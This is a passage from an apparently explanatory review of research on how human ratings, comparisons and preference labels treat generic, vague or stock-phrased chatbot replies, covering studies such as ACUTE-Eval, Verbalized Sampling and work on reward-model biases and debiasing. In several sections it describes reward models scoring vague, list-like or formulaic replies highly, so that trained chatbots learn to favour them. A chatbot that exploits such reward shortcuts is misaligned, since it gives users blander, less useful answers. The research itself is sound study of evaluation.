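Here the turn-by-turn choices showed most clearly which chatbot was weaker, while onlookers who read whole conversations hardly noticed that it sounded less human. Smith and colleagues suggest that people easily notice when a reply ignores what they have just written, but that this is less obvious to someone skimming two conversations. Participants' scores fit this explanation, because they also separated the two chatbots on humanness and interest better than onlookers' judgements did.

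So the rater's role probably does matter here. This is also relevant to See and colleagues' conjecture that crowdworkers judge odd replies harshly and generic ones leniently, since participants may well judge odd replies more harshly than onlookers do.

Some workers chose the Reddit-only chatbot's replies, and they tended to mention topics when explaining why, such as "robot", "softball" and "paris". Those who chose the main version more often cited the flow of the conversation, with words like "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges". Smith and colleagues conclude that workers who chose the Reddit-only chatbot often accepted a less natural reply because it referred to something specific.

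The marks on single replies show the same trade-off. Workers marked 39% of the Reddit-only chatbot's replies as interesting and 55% as engaging, compared with 35% and 71% for the version without a minimum length. The difference in interest could be due to chance, but a researcher who looked only at the marks for interest would have had no reason to prefer the version without a minimum length, which was the more sensible chatbot. That version did receive a higher final score for interest, 3.76 compared with 3.30.

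In the remaining comparison, between the large and small versions, scores from 1 to 5 separated the chatbots most clearly. They implied win rates of 60% to 66% for the larger chatbot, whereas turn-by-turn choices gave 49% to 55%. Scores can therefore be sensitive to some differences, and Smith and colleagues recommend no single method. But they compared only three pairs of chatbots, so it's hard to tell which differences each method is good at finding.

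### Single replies and whole conversations

For the chatbots with and without a minimum length, small preferences between single replies could account for the large preference between whole conversations. An earlier experiment, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), had a different result. It compared a chatbot trained to keep conversations going with one that used the 2015 penalty on generic replies described earlier.

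The new chatbot learned by talking to a copy of itself and collecting a reward for each reply. One part of the reward was based on eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". For a reply a, it was

r₁ = −(1/8) × Σ (1/N) log p(s | a),

where the sum runs over the eight dull replies s, N is the number of tokens in s, and p(s | a) is the probability that an ordinary chatbot would answer a with s. The chatbot therefore earned more for replies that were unlikely to get a dull answer. This made up a quarter of the total reward. Another quarter penalised similarity to the chatbot's own previous turn, and the remaining half was for coherence.

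The items were 500 messages with single replies and 200 conversations in which each chatbot talked to itself for five turns. Three judges assessed each item and could declare a tie.

| What judges saw | Question | New chatbot won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | Which is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies | Which is easier to respond to? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn self-chats | Which is of higher quality? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

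Excluding ties, the new chatbot won 53% of the general comparisons of single replies and 86% of the comparisons of conversations. Independent judgments of each turn can't explain this difference, because a chatbot that wins each turn 53% of the time wins a majority of five turns only about 55% of the time. The people who judged conversations must have seen something that single replies did not show.

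The older chatbot was probably getting stuck in loops. In one of its printed conversations, both sides answer "See you later." until the end. In another, one side keeps answering "I don't know what you are talking about", and the other keeps replying that its partner is the confused one. In a separate test, the older chatbot's conversations with itself lasted 3.4 turns on average before a dull reply or a near-repetition, and the new one's lasted 4.5. So many of the older chatbot's five-turn conversations had probably broken down before the end. A judge who sees only single replies has no reason to reject "See you later.", because it is a good reply the first time.

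Real conversations might not expose the same fault as clearly. A person who received "See you later." twice would leave or change the subject, whereas a copy of the chatbot says it again.

The second row of the table shows how much the question put to judges can matter when everything else stays the same. Under the instructions printed for this test in *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), judges see two short exchanges and decide which final turn is easier to respond to. The new chatbot often ended with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?", where the older one stopped at "I'm 16." Judges who were asked to choose the better reply had no clear preference, but when judges were asked which turn was easier to respond to, most of those with a preference favoured the new chatbot. Asking about ease of response may therefore identify replies that close a conversation down, without the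 need to collect whole conversations. But it would also reward a chatbot for adding "What about you?" to everything, and it may penalise replies that are already specific, such as "I'm 16."

Comparisons of single replies can also show a clear difference. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) used the same protocol to test a chatbot whose reward came from a second network trained to tell human replies from machine ones. This chatbot beat the same older chatbot by 62% to 18% on single replies and by 72% to 10% on conversations. The 2016 chatbot therefore seems to have nearly tied on single replies because it had learned to keep a conversation going, not because judges are generally unable to tell single replies apart.

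### Scores, comparisons and behaviour labels

Later researchers tried replacing broad judgments with a list of specific behaviours. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had 46 students hold 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chatbots. Trained annotators then scored whole conversations from 1 to 5, scored each reply from 1 to 5, compared conversations side by side, and gave each reply 16 yes-or-no labels for behaviours such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or showing empathy.

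None of the 16 labels is for a generic reply. The closest is "follow-up", for a reply that explores, elaborates on or asks about what the user has just written. A bland reply usually wouldn't get this label, but neither would a specific reply that introduces a new topic. A bland reply such as "I am so happy for you!" could also get the label for empathy.

The scores and comparisons did cover genericness, because one of their eight qualities was informativeness, defined as unique, non-generic information specific to the context. Finch and colleagues tested how well annotators' judgments predicted the overall quality ratings the students gave after their own chats. Informativeness and the other measures of knowledge were poor predictors. Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were much better predictors, and common-sense errors were among the strongest.

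This could mean that people who chat with a bot don't much mind generic replies, but the choice of chatbots makes that conclusion doubtful. Finch and colleagues started with six chatbots and, after a pilot test, dropped two that couldn't hold a satisfying conversation. One of the two, CEM, was designed for empathy and averaged 1.1 out of 5 over 12 conversations. In the conversation the paper prints, a student talks about starting work, and CEM replies "I am sure you will be fine!" and "I am so happy for you!". When the student asks what CEM does for work, it answers "I am sure you will do great!"

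CEM is close to a natural version of GenericBot, and raters marked it down even on a plain 1-to-5 scale. See and colleagues' well-formed generic chatbot lost nothing on a similar scale, but their conversations were shorter and their chatbot could at least respond to a question. CEM's replies also failed to make sense as answers, so blandness alone can't explain its score. Finch and colleagues note that CEM was reasonable at single replies, which again suggests that the fault became serious only over many turns. The full study left out the blandest candidate, so it could only show how much informativeness mattered among four chatbots that had already passed a quality test.

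Finch and colleagues also counted the significant differences each method found. With eight qualities and six pairs of chatbots, each of the three traditional methods could find up to 48. Scores for each reply found 26, scores for whole conversations found 18, and side-by-side comparisons found 6. For informativeness alone, the counts were 4, 2 and 1 out of 6, respectively. The "follow-up" label found differences in 5 of the 6 pairs.

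This appears to contradict the ACUTE-Eval study's claim that comparisons are more sensitive than scores, but the sample sizes partly explain the difference. There were only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, so even without ties one chatbot had to win at least 23, or 72%, for a significant result. The 32 conversations per chatbot gave many more scores of single replies, and a test that treats replies from one conversation as independent can overstate the certainty of a difference. Scores for whole conversations didn't have this advantage but were still more sensitive than comparisons.

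The results also depend on which chatbots are tested. Smith and colleagues found comparisons far more sensitive than scores only for the pair of chatbots that differed in reply length, and Finch and colleagues did not set out to vary length. Comparisons may therefore be better than scores at detecting differences in reply length, but not differences in general.

### Participants and onlookers

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) uses the same 400 conversations to test more directly whether it matters who does the judging. The participants were the 46 students who had chatted with the bots, and the three groups of onlookers were 8 other students from the same university, 32 crowdworkers and 3 chatbot developers. All of them rated the same eight qualities using the same instructions. The table gives their agreement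 on informativeness as Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement).

| Groups | Scores from 1 to 5 | Side-by-side comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and student onlookers | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Participants and crowdworkers | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Participants and developers | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Student onlookers and crowdworkers | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers among themselves | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Participants and onlookers barely agreed on which conversations contained generic replies. They agreed more on overall quality, where agreement between participants and student onlookers was 0.28 for scores and 0.32 for comparisons.

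Taking part in the conversation may not explain the disagreement. In the scores, student onlookers and crowdworkers disagreed with each other almost as much, although neither group had chatted. The comparisons fit that explanation better, because those two groups agreed more with each other than either did with the participants. But there were only eight student onlookers, and each conversation had only one participant, so nobody can tell how well participants would have agreed among themselves. What counts as "non-generic" may simply depend on the reader. Someone who has never heard of a band may find a reply naming it full of information, while a fan may find it obvious.

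Disagreement about single conversations matters less when the aim is to rank chatbots, since much of it averages out. Finch and colleagues measured how far apart each group placed every pair of chatbots. Developers tended to see larger differences than anyone else. Among the other groups, the results from scores rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, while the results from comparisons varied more. The two non-expert groups of onlookers agreed most closely on informativeness, especially in comparisons. Finch and colleagues consider informativeness one of the more objective qualities, and they recommend using outsiders to judge such qualities.

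That advice conflicts with the view of Svikhnushina and colleagues that the person who chats should also be the judge, though they were concerned with emotions. Agreement among outside raters is also a weak reason to prefer them for judging blandness. Two of them may agree that a reply contains unusual details, but the participant knows better whether those details were useful.

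## What human labels in preference datasets reward

Developers collect large numbers of human judgments to train chatbots, and researchers can later use those labels to find features that the winning replies share. Because nobody added deliberately bland replies to these datasets, an analyst has to measure some property of each reply, such as its length or how predictable its wording is, and control statistically for quality.

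### Predictable wording

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour typical replies even when they are no better than the alternatives, a tendency they call typicality bias. The paper treats a reply as more typical when a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not trained on human feedback, gives it a higher probability.

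They write the reward that raters give to a reply y to a message x as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x),

where u is the reply's true usefulness, p is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical wording.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same message and had equal correctness ratings. They calculated each reply's average log-probability per token, then used logistic regression to predict from the difference between the two averages which reply had the higher helpfulness rating.

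The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, with standard errors of about 0.07. When two replies differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so it was preferred about 59% of the time. The researchers also ran the regression on 28,283 pairs, including pairs whose replies differed in correctness, and adjusted for that difference. α was slightly lower, but the odds ratio rose to about 1.8 because typicality varied roughly twice as much across these pairs.

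Equally correct replies can still differ in quality, though. A clear, well-organised reply is probably easier to predict than a muddled one, and raters have good reason to find it more helpful. The regression also doesn't control for length. The later words of a long reply are usually easier for a base model to predict, because it has more text to go on, so a preference for longer replies could look like a preference for typical ones.

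A reply can be typical without being generic. The regression uses the probability of a reply given the message, and "My name is Robert" is quite probable after "What is your name?". Li and colleagues' penalty on generic replies instead used the reply's probability regardless of the message. Nobody has put that probability into the HelpSteer regression, so the result could reflect a preference for relevant replies as well as conventional ones.

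A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* gives weaker evidence. Five base models each scored 2,500 pairs from four datasets, and the researchers counted how often the winning reply was the more probable one. In HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, this happened 56% to 61% of the time. The range was only 52% to 56% in a dataset of human choices between summaries, and the lowest figure is within the margin of error of 50%. The test didn't control for correctness, so the winners may have been better replies. The figures were about as high for labels from GPT-4 (58% to 60%), so the pattern isn't specific to human raters.

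Even a mild bias could matter when many replies are equally good. Training on a reward usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. In theory, the best trained model then gives each reply a probability proportional to

p(y | x)^γ × exp(u(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When replies are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, and the exponent γ exaggerates whatever the base model already favoured. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one about a mugging each time.

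The HelpSteer estimate probably implies a much smaller effect than this suggests, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply while the regression used the average per token. Suppose two equally good jokes are each 20 tokens long, the base model gives the first twice the probability of the second, and β is 0.1. Putting α = 0.57 into the formula gives γ = 6.7, which makes the first joke about 100 times as probable as the second. Dividing α by 20 to match the regression's per-token average gives γ = 1.29, which makes the first joke only 2.4 times as probable. Typicality bias may well reduce variety, but the regression doesn't show that it causes most of the sameness in trained chatbots.

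Training doesn't seem to remove less typical replies entirely. When a chatbot was asked for several replies along with their probabilities, its creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when it was asked for one reply at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity.

### Ratings without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no preference and give a score because the task requires one. Explanations based on typicality bias depend on raters having a preference.

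In survey research, a 1964 study found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can also greatly change the results. Other research found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. They may choose one option in a direct comparison but rate the other higher, so ratings and direct comparisons could favour different chatbots even if both groups of raters were careful.

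Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 683 pairs in the dataset in which one person had rated replies to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs, or 20%.

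That figure overstates the inconsistency. The replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, the rater had scored two different replies and may have had a good reason to score them differently. In 44 of the 65 pairs, the replies also came from the same chatbot. The researchers read these 44 and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25, including all 18 with "generic" content.

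"Generic" here describes the user's message, such as a greeting or a thank-you, so the finding doesn't cover "That's great!" as a reply to someone's news. The finding is also close to circular, because the researchers classified a case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, and they had decided that nobody could about greetings. But a rater might tire of reading "Hi there!", or score it lower after seeing a warmer greeting from another chatbot. The researchers also classified only inconsistent scores, so they can't say how often people rate greetings consistently.

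Even if raters score greetings at random, this wouldn't reward bland replies unless the raters also had a habit that favoured such replies. Scores of 10, 50 and 100, for example, average 53, so a reward model would learn that the greeting is mediocre.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether labels reflect real preferences before training on them. Developers could show some items again in a later session, reword them, or swap the order of two replies. They could then drop or downweight labels that don't seem to reflect a preference, and rewrite questions that different raters understand differently. One version weights each rater's contribution to the reward model's training by a reliability score. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this produces better reward models.

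Filtering could also change what the labels favour. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who dropped most labels on chatbot replies to greetings and thanks would lose many examples where a short, generic reply is right.

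### Stock phrases

A reply can be specific to its context and still use a phrase that the chatbot uses everywhere. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied phrases that set a claim against a rejected alternative, mainly "rather than". The frequency of "rather than" in research papers on language technology rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, and recent GPT models used it even more when asked to write such papers.

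The researchers examined four datasets of paired replies to find out whether raters reward these phrases. People chose the winners in HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) and HelpSteer3 (22,000), while language models chose them in UltraFeedback (61,000) and the Tülu 3 mixture (270,000). A logistic regression predicted the winner from whether each reply contained the phrase, adjusting for the difference in log length. The table shows how much the phrase multiplied a reply's odds of winning.

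| Phrase | HelpSteer2, people | HelpSteer3, people | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | Tülu 3, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

When two replies are equally long and otherwise evenly matched, the one with "rather than" wins 58% of the time at an odds ratio of 1.37, and 55% at 1.24. These effects are modest, similar in size to that of one standard deviation of typicality.

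The regression controls only for length, so raters may have preferred some replies because they weighed two options, which can make a reply better. The results for "instead of" suggest that this explains part of the effect. Raters favoured that phrase about as much as "rather than", yet it became less common in research papers between 2019 and 2026. If raters' preference for a phrase were enough to spread it, both phrases should have become more common.

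The researchers also tested the phrase "rather than" more directly, using reward models instead of people. They took 424 sentences from research papers and made two altered versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. All four reward models scored the original highest on average. But the version with the replacement clause kept 54% to 70% of the original's advantage over the shortened sentence, so most of that advantage came from having more text.

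It's also unclear whether training on preferences makes chatbots use the phrase more. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions of one open model, Tülu 3 8B, write papers, and the version with preference training used "rather than" no more consistently than the version before it. However, GPT-4o produced the labels for that training, and they favoured the phrase only slightly, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of human labels.

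A rater who compares two replies has little reason to object to one "rather than". Two of the researchers labelled 652 uses from 2026 papers without knowing their source, and found 11.5% and 8.3% of them annoying. But the average paper contained eight uses. If each one is annoying with probability p, independently of the rest, then a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

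1 − (1 − p)^k.

By this calculation, 51% of the papers would annoy the first reader at least once, and 42% the second. These percentages are rough because the two readers rarely objected to the same sentences and both had expected the newer papers to annoy them. Still, the calculation shows how a phrase can win individual comparisons and become tiresome over a long text, as BlenderBot's "lot of fun" might have.

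### Hedging, evasion and instructions

Labelling instructions can reward a cautious reply directly. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates replies on four qualities, including honesty, which the dataset defines partly as expressing uncertainty. A judge that follows this definition literally will give credit for a hedge even when the reply didn't need one. But GPT-4's ratings neither favoured nor penalised "rather than", so a rubric that rewards uncertainty doesn't necessarily reward every phrase that sounds careful.

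Without a clear instruction, raters may be unsure how to rate an evasive reply. In PRISM, someone asked whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model, and the chatbot answered that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character takes careful study. The same person rated this reply 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A reply in which the chatbot agreed to stop discussing slavery got ratings of 90 and 59. Guidelines that defined declining to answer as a virtue or a fault would probably make such labels more consistent, and would also determine whether chatbots learn to evade.

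UltraFeedback includes an experiment on a related kind of instruction, given to the chatbots that wrote the replies. For each of the 256,000 replies, the dataset's creators added a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, to the chatbot's instructions. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the wording of the replies, adjusting for length, the chatbot and the source of the question. Relative to the helpfulness principle, honesty raised the odds of using "rather than" by 15% and "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. So chatbots told to be honest corrected or qualified their claims more often, and emphasised them less, than those told to be helpful.

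Asking chatbots to state how confident they were did not make them use any of these phrases more often. A specific instruction may therefore produce useful information about uncertainty where a general appeal to honesty only changes the tone. The chatbots dated from 2023, and current ones may respond differently.

### Disagreement over open-ended replies

Most preference datasets have only a few labels per item, which can make a matter of taste look like a consensus. If 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% the other, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time.

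*Artificial Hivemind*, the study that measured how similar chatbots' replies are, also collected far more labels per item. Jiang and colleagues chose 50 open-ended requests, with 15 replies and 10 pairs of replies for each. Twenty-five people judged each reply and each pair, which gave 18,750 ratings from 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons. They often disagreed about which reply in a pair was better, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly across all the answer options.

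Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models and 4 language models acting as judges. The correlations were much lower among replies of similar quality and among replies that raters disagreed about. They conclude that current reward models give different scores to replies that people like equally, which would teach a chatbot to overuse the ones that score higher.

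Some of that drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate everywhere, because correlations shrink when the items being compared are more alike. For example, if the spread of human ratings halves, a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35, even if a model's scores follow those ratings just as closely. Choosing replies of similar quality narrows the spread by design. Choosing replies that divide raters probably narrows it too, because when raters' scores for a reply range from 1 to 5, their average tends to be near 3.

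The measure of disagreement for pairs has another weakness. If n₁ and n₂ people prefer each reply, t call it a tie, and N people vote in total, it is

1 − (max(n₁, n₂) + t/2) / N.

If 25 raters split 13–12 between two replies, the pair scores 0.48. If all 25 call it a tie, the pair scores 0.50, although they agree completely. The measure can therefore give nearly the same score to pairs that nobody cares about and pairs that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. Only the second kind resembles the mixed tastes that could make a bland reply everyone's second choice.

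The dataset has both ratings and comparisons from many people, so it could help show whether generic replies do better in one format than the other. Someone would first have to label the generic replies, because Jiang and colleagues did not.

### Why raters also choose longer replies

Plenty of evidence shows that raters choose longer and more detailed replies, which suggests that they don't simply like bland text. BlenderBot won far more comparisons once it had to write at least 20 tokens. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research on newer models which found that raters prefer longer replies, that chatbots' replies grow longer in training as a result, and that much of the measured gain from training on preferences comes from length. Raters also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

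Raters can prefer both detail and familiarity because a reply can be both detailed and conventional. Suppose the user with the sewing machine could get one of three replies. The first is "That's great!". The second congratulates her and lists five things to do with an old machine, such as oiling it, checking the belt and testing it on scrap fabric. The third asks whether her grandmother's last piece of sewing was still under the needle. Raters who like detail would choose the second reply, and so would raters who like familiar advice in a familiar format. That reply is specific to people with old sewing machines, but everyone who mentions having one might get the same list.

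Training on such choices would push a chatbot away from "That's great!" and towards the list. Its replies would become longer and more specific to the topic, but different users would get more similar replies on the same topic. The labels would therefore penalise unspecific replies like GenericBot's but reward another kind of bland reply, the stock idea, such as comparing time to a river.

The preference for length can also hide other faults, such as vagueness. In datasets of assistant tasks, both replies in a pair usually come from capable language models, so raters probably seldom see a reply as empty as "That's great!" next to a good one. The regressions therefore mostly describe choices between two fairly full answers. To separate the preferences, a single regression would need to include each reply's length, its probability with and without the user's message, and people's judgments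 of how specific it is.

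## Reward models trained on different kinds of human label

A reward model can score bland replies higher because the people who labelled its training data preferred them, or because it learned a shortcut that happens to lead to bland text even though those people didn't prefer it. Developers have to change the labels to fix the first problem, but a few extra training examples may be enough to fix the second.

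As an example of a shortcut, suppose raters like lists, and vague replies happen to be lists more often than specific ones. A reward model that learns to score lists highly will then score many vague replies highly, even if every rater shown two lists would pick the more specific one. To distinguish this shortcut from a copied bias, researchers need pairs of replies that differ in one feature, people's choices between them, and the labels used to train the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected all three for five features, including vagueness.

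### Pairs of replies that differ in one feature

Each test pair starts from a reply written by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. GPT-4o rewrites the reply to exaggerate one feature, such as vagueness, and then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because any rewriting tends to change the wording in other small ways, and the effects of those changes could be confused with the effect of the feature.

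The two rewrites for vagueness are roughly the same length. The first covers more of the topic in less detail, and the second goes into more depth on the most relevant aspect. Each pair therefore contrasts breadth with depth, and neither reply is generic.

The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language technology, 78 of them written by people. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose scientific questions because vagueness is clearly a flaw in answers to them. For each pair of answers, they recorded whether a reward model scored the vague version higher and whether its choice matched the majority of three human judges. Three of the paper's authors judged these pairs because the task needed specialist knowledge, while crowdworkers judged the pairs for the other features.

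The four reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines about 80,000 comparisons from several preference datasets.

### Vague and specific replies

On average, the reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs and differed from the human majority in more than half. People chose the vague version much less often.

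Choosing at random would produce 50% disagreement with the judges. With about 100 pairs, the observed 61% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the reward models' lean towards vague replies is only just distinguishable from chance. The result shows more clearly that these models failed to penalise vagueness. That is still a serious weakness, because training a chatbot with such a reward model wouldn't discourage vague replies.

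The replies in each pair may also differ in structure, not just vagueness. In the pair printed in the paper, someone asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific reply is continuous prose about particular kinds of model and how to train them. The vague reply covers eight labelled topics, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", in a sentence or so each. This closely resembles a list, and in a separate test the same reward models preferred a more structured version of a reply 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague replies had this form, the reward models could have been responding to the labels rather than the vagueness.

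The two versions may also differ in accuracy, because GPT-4o wrote the specific version by rewriting the vague one and had to supply the missing details itself. If some of those details were wrong, a reward model's preference for the vague version would be justified. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that the raters who produce training labels may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false.

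The choice of judges probably affected the result too. The three authors who acted as judges knew the research area and were studying vagueness as a fault. Their choices were fairly consistent, with an agreement score of 85.7%, compared with 71% to 75% for random choices. But a crowdworker who has never heard of clarification questions might find the eight-topic overview more impressive. If so, the reward models' preferences were closer to those of ordinary raters than the comparison suggests.

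Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three large language models, including GPT-4o itself, to choose between the replies directly. These models, too, picked the vague version more often than people did, so replacing human raters with a language model may make the problem worse.

### Copied from the labels or added by the model

To trace the biases to the labels, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of replies from the reward models' training data. When only one reply in a pair was a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that reply 54.4% of the time. The reward models could have learned both preferences from these labels.

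Selecting replies by reward score can exaggerate a preference even when the reward model has learned it accurately. If raters choose the list 65.5% of the time, a system that always picks the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal replies will pick the list every time.

This can't explain the results for vagueness, because the models tended to favour vague replies in the test pairs, while people rejected most of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that vagueness correlated with people's choices about equally in the training data and the test pairs, so the training labels probably didn't reward vagueness either. The reward models more likely added this bias themselves, perhaps by rewarding lists or broad coverage.

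On average, people slightly disliked the five features (the mean correlation with their choices in the test pairs was −0.12), while the reward models' choices favoured them (+0.36).

The source of the vagueness bias is uncertain for two reasons. First, GPT-4o decided which training replies were vague, and it may have missed the cases that mattered. Second, not all the training labels are human, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them that way. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the Skywork collection includes a dataset with judgments from GPT-4. If GPT-4 favours vague replies, as other language models did in this test, some of the bias could have come from its labels.

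### Training a reward model against vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with extra training examples. For vagueness, they took training pairs in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing reply vague, and trained the reward model to score the original winner above the vague version. They used 1,000 such pairs for vagueness and between 500 and 1,000 for each of the other features.

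The table shows the change in percentage points after this training, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often the model picked the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
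| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The preference for vague replies fell the most. The reward models now picked the vague version in about 31% of pairs, although they still disagreed with the human majority in more than a quarter of pairs. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. With a combined version that used 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models picked the vague reply in 38.5% of pairs, and their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

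The large effect of just 1,000 examples supports the idea that the bias was a shortcut. But GPT-4o wrote the vague replies for both training and testing using the same instructions, so the reward models may have partly learned to recognise the style of these rewrites. A test on vague replies written by people or other chatbots would be more convincing.

A developer could use the same method against generic replies, by replacing the losing reply in each pair with something like "That's great!", but the results for lists and sycophancy suggest a risk. People liked lists about as much as the original reward models did, and Bharadwaj and colleagues think the extra training overcorrected. If every generic reply in the new examples loses, the reward model may also learn to reject "Bye!" as an answer to "See you tomorrow!". The examples would need to include some messages where the generic reply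 is the right one.

### Ratings and comparisons as labels

All four reward models learned from comparisons, so none of this shows whether the rating protocol matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested some reward models trained on ratings of replies and others trained on comparisons of the same replies.

Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, wrote five replies to each of about 5,200 instructions. Crowdworkers judged 500 pairs of these replies. One group of 13 workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 picked the better of two or called them equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment. A generic reply can meet all three named criteria.

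The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which reply in each pair had scored higher. The results matched the direct comparisons for only 40.6% of pairs. In about 45% of pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, while in 14% the methods produced opposite winners. Ratings produced more ties than direct comparisons did, 41% against 31%.

Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary noise, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that people judge differently in the two formats. They found that one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side called a tie. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so people using different formats agreed about as well as people using the same one. The format may still add some disagreement, because the 63.1%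 is between two verdicts of three workers each, which should be steadier than one worker's choice.

One of the printed examples resembles the pattern in See and colleagues' experiment, where chatbots that gave more specific replies won comparisons without scoring much higher. Two replies tried to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, and both ignored most of the instructions. The plainer reply lost the comparison two votes to one, and a worker who voted against it called it "kind of boring". Other workers, who saw each reply separately, gave the plainer one an average of about 4 out of 7 and the other about 2, mainly because the other broke more rules. This is only one example, and Bansal and colleagues did not measure how bland the replies were overall.

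Neither length nor vocabulary made any difference. Winning and losing replies both averaged 49.5 words, with almost the same number of distinct words. Raters in other studies have strongly preferred longer replies, but the replies here all came from one chatbot with a strict length limit, so their lengths may have varied too little for a preference to appear.

### Replies chosen by each reward model

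The human labels were too few to train a reward model, so Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the language model behind the original ChatGPT, produce about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. They trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 replies to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. People judged the selected replies against those from an older OpenAI model, using either ratings or comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

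| Labels used for training | Gain when people compared replies | Gain when people rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

When people compared replies, training the reward model on comparisons helped by about 6 points, though that gap is only around twice its standard error. When people rated replies, the two reward models differed by a negligible 0.7 points. The human results therefore support only half of Bansal and colleagues' interpretation, which is that each kind of evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same kind of label.

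The match was clearer when GPT-3.5 judged the results, but GPT-3.5 had also supplied the labels. A reward model trained on its ratings may simply have learned what GPT-3.5 tends to rate highly.

The two reward models also differed in their number of labels and training method. In another test, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models the same way. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, each model still did better in the format its labels came from. This suggests that label format can affect which replies a chatbot sends. Nobody checked whether the comparison-trained model picked less bland replies.

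### Scores and comparisons from the same annotators

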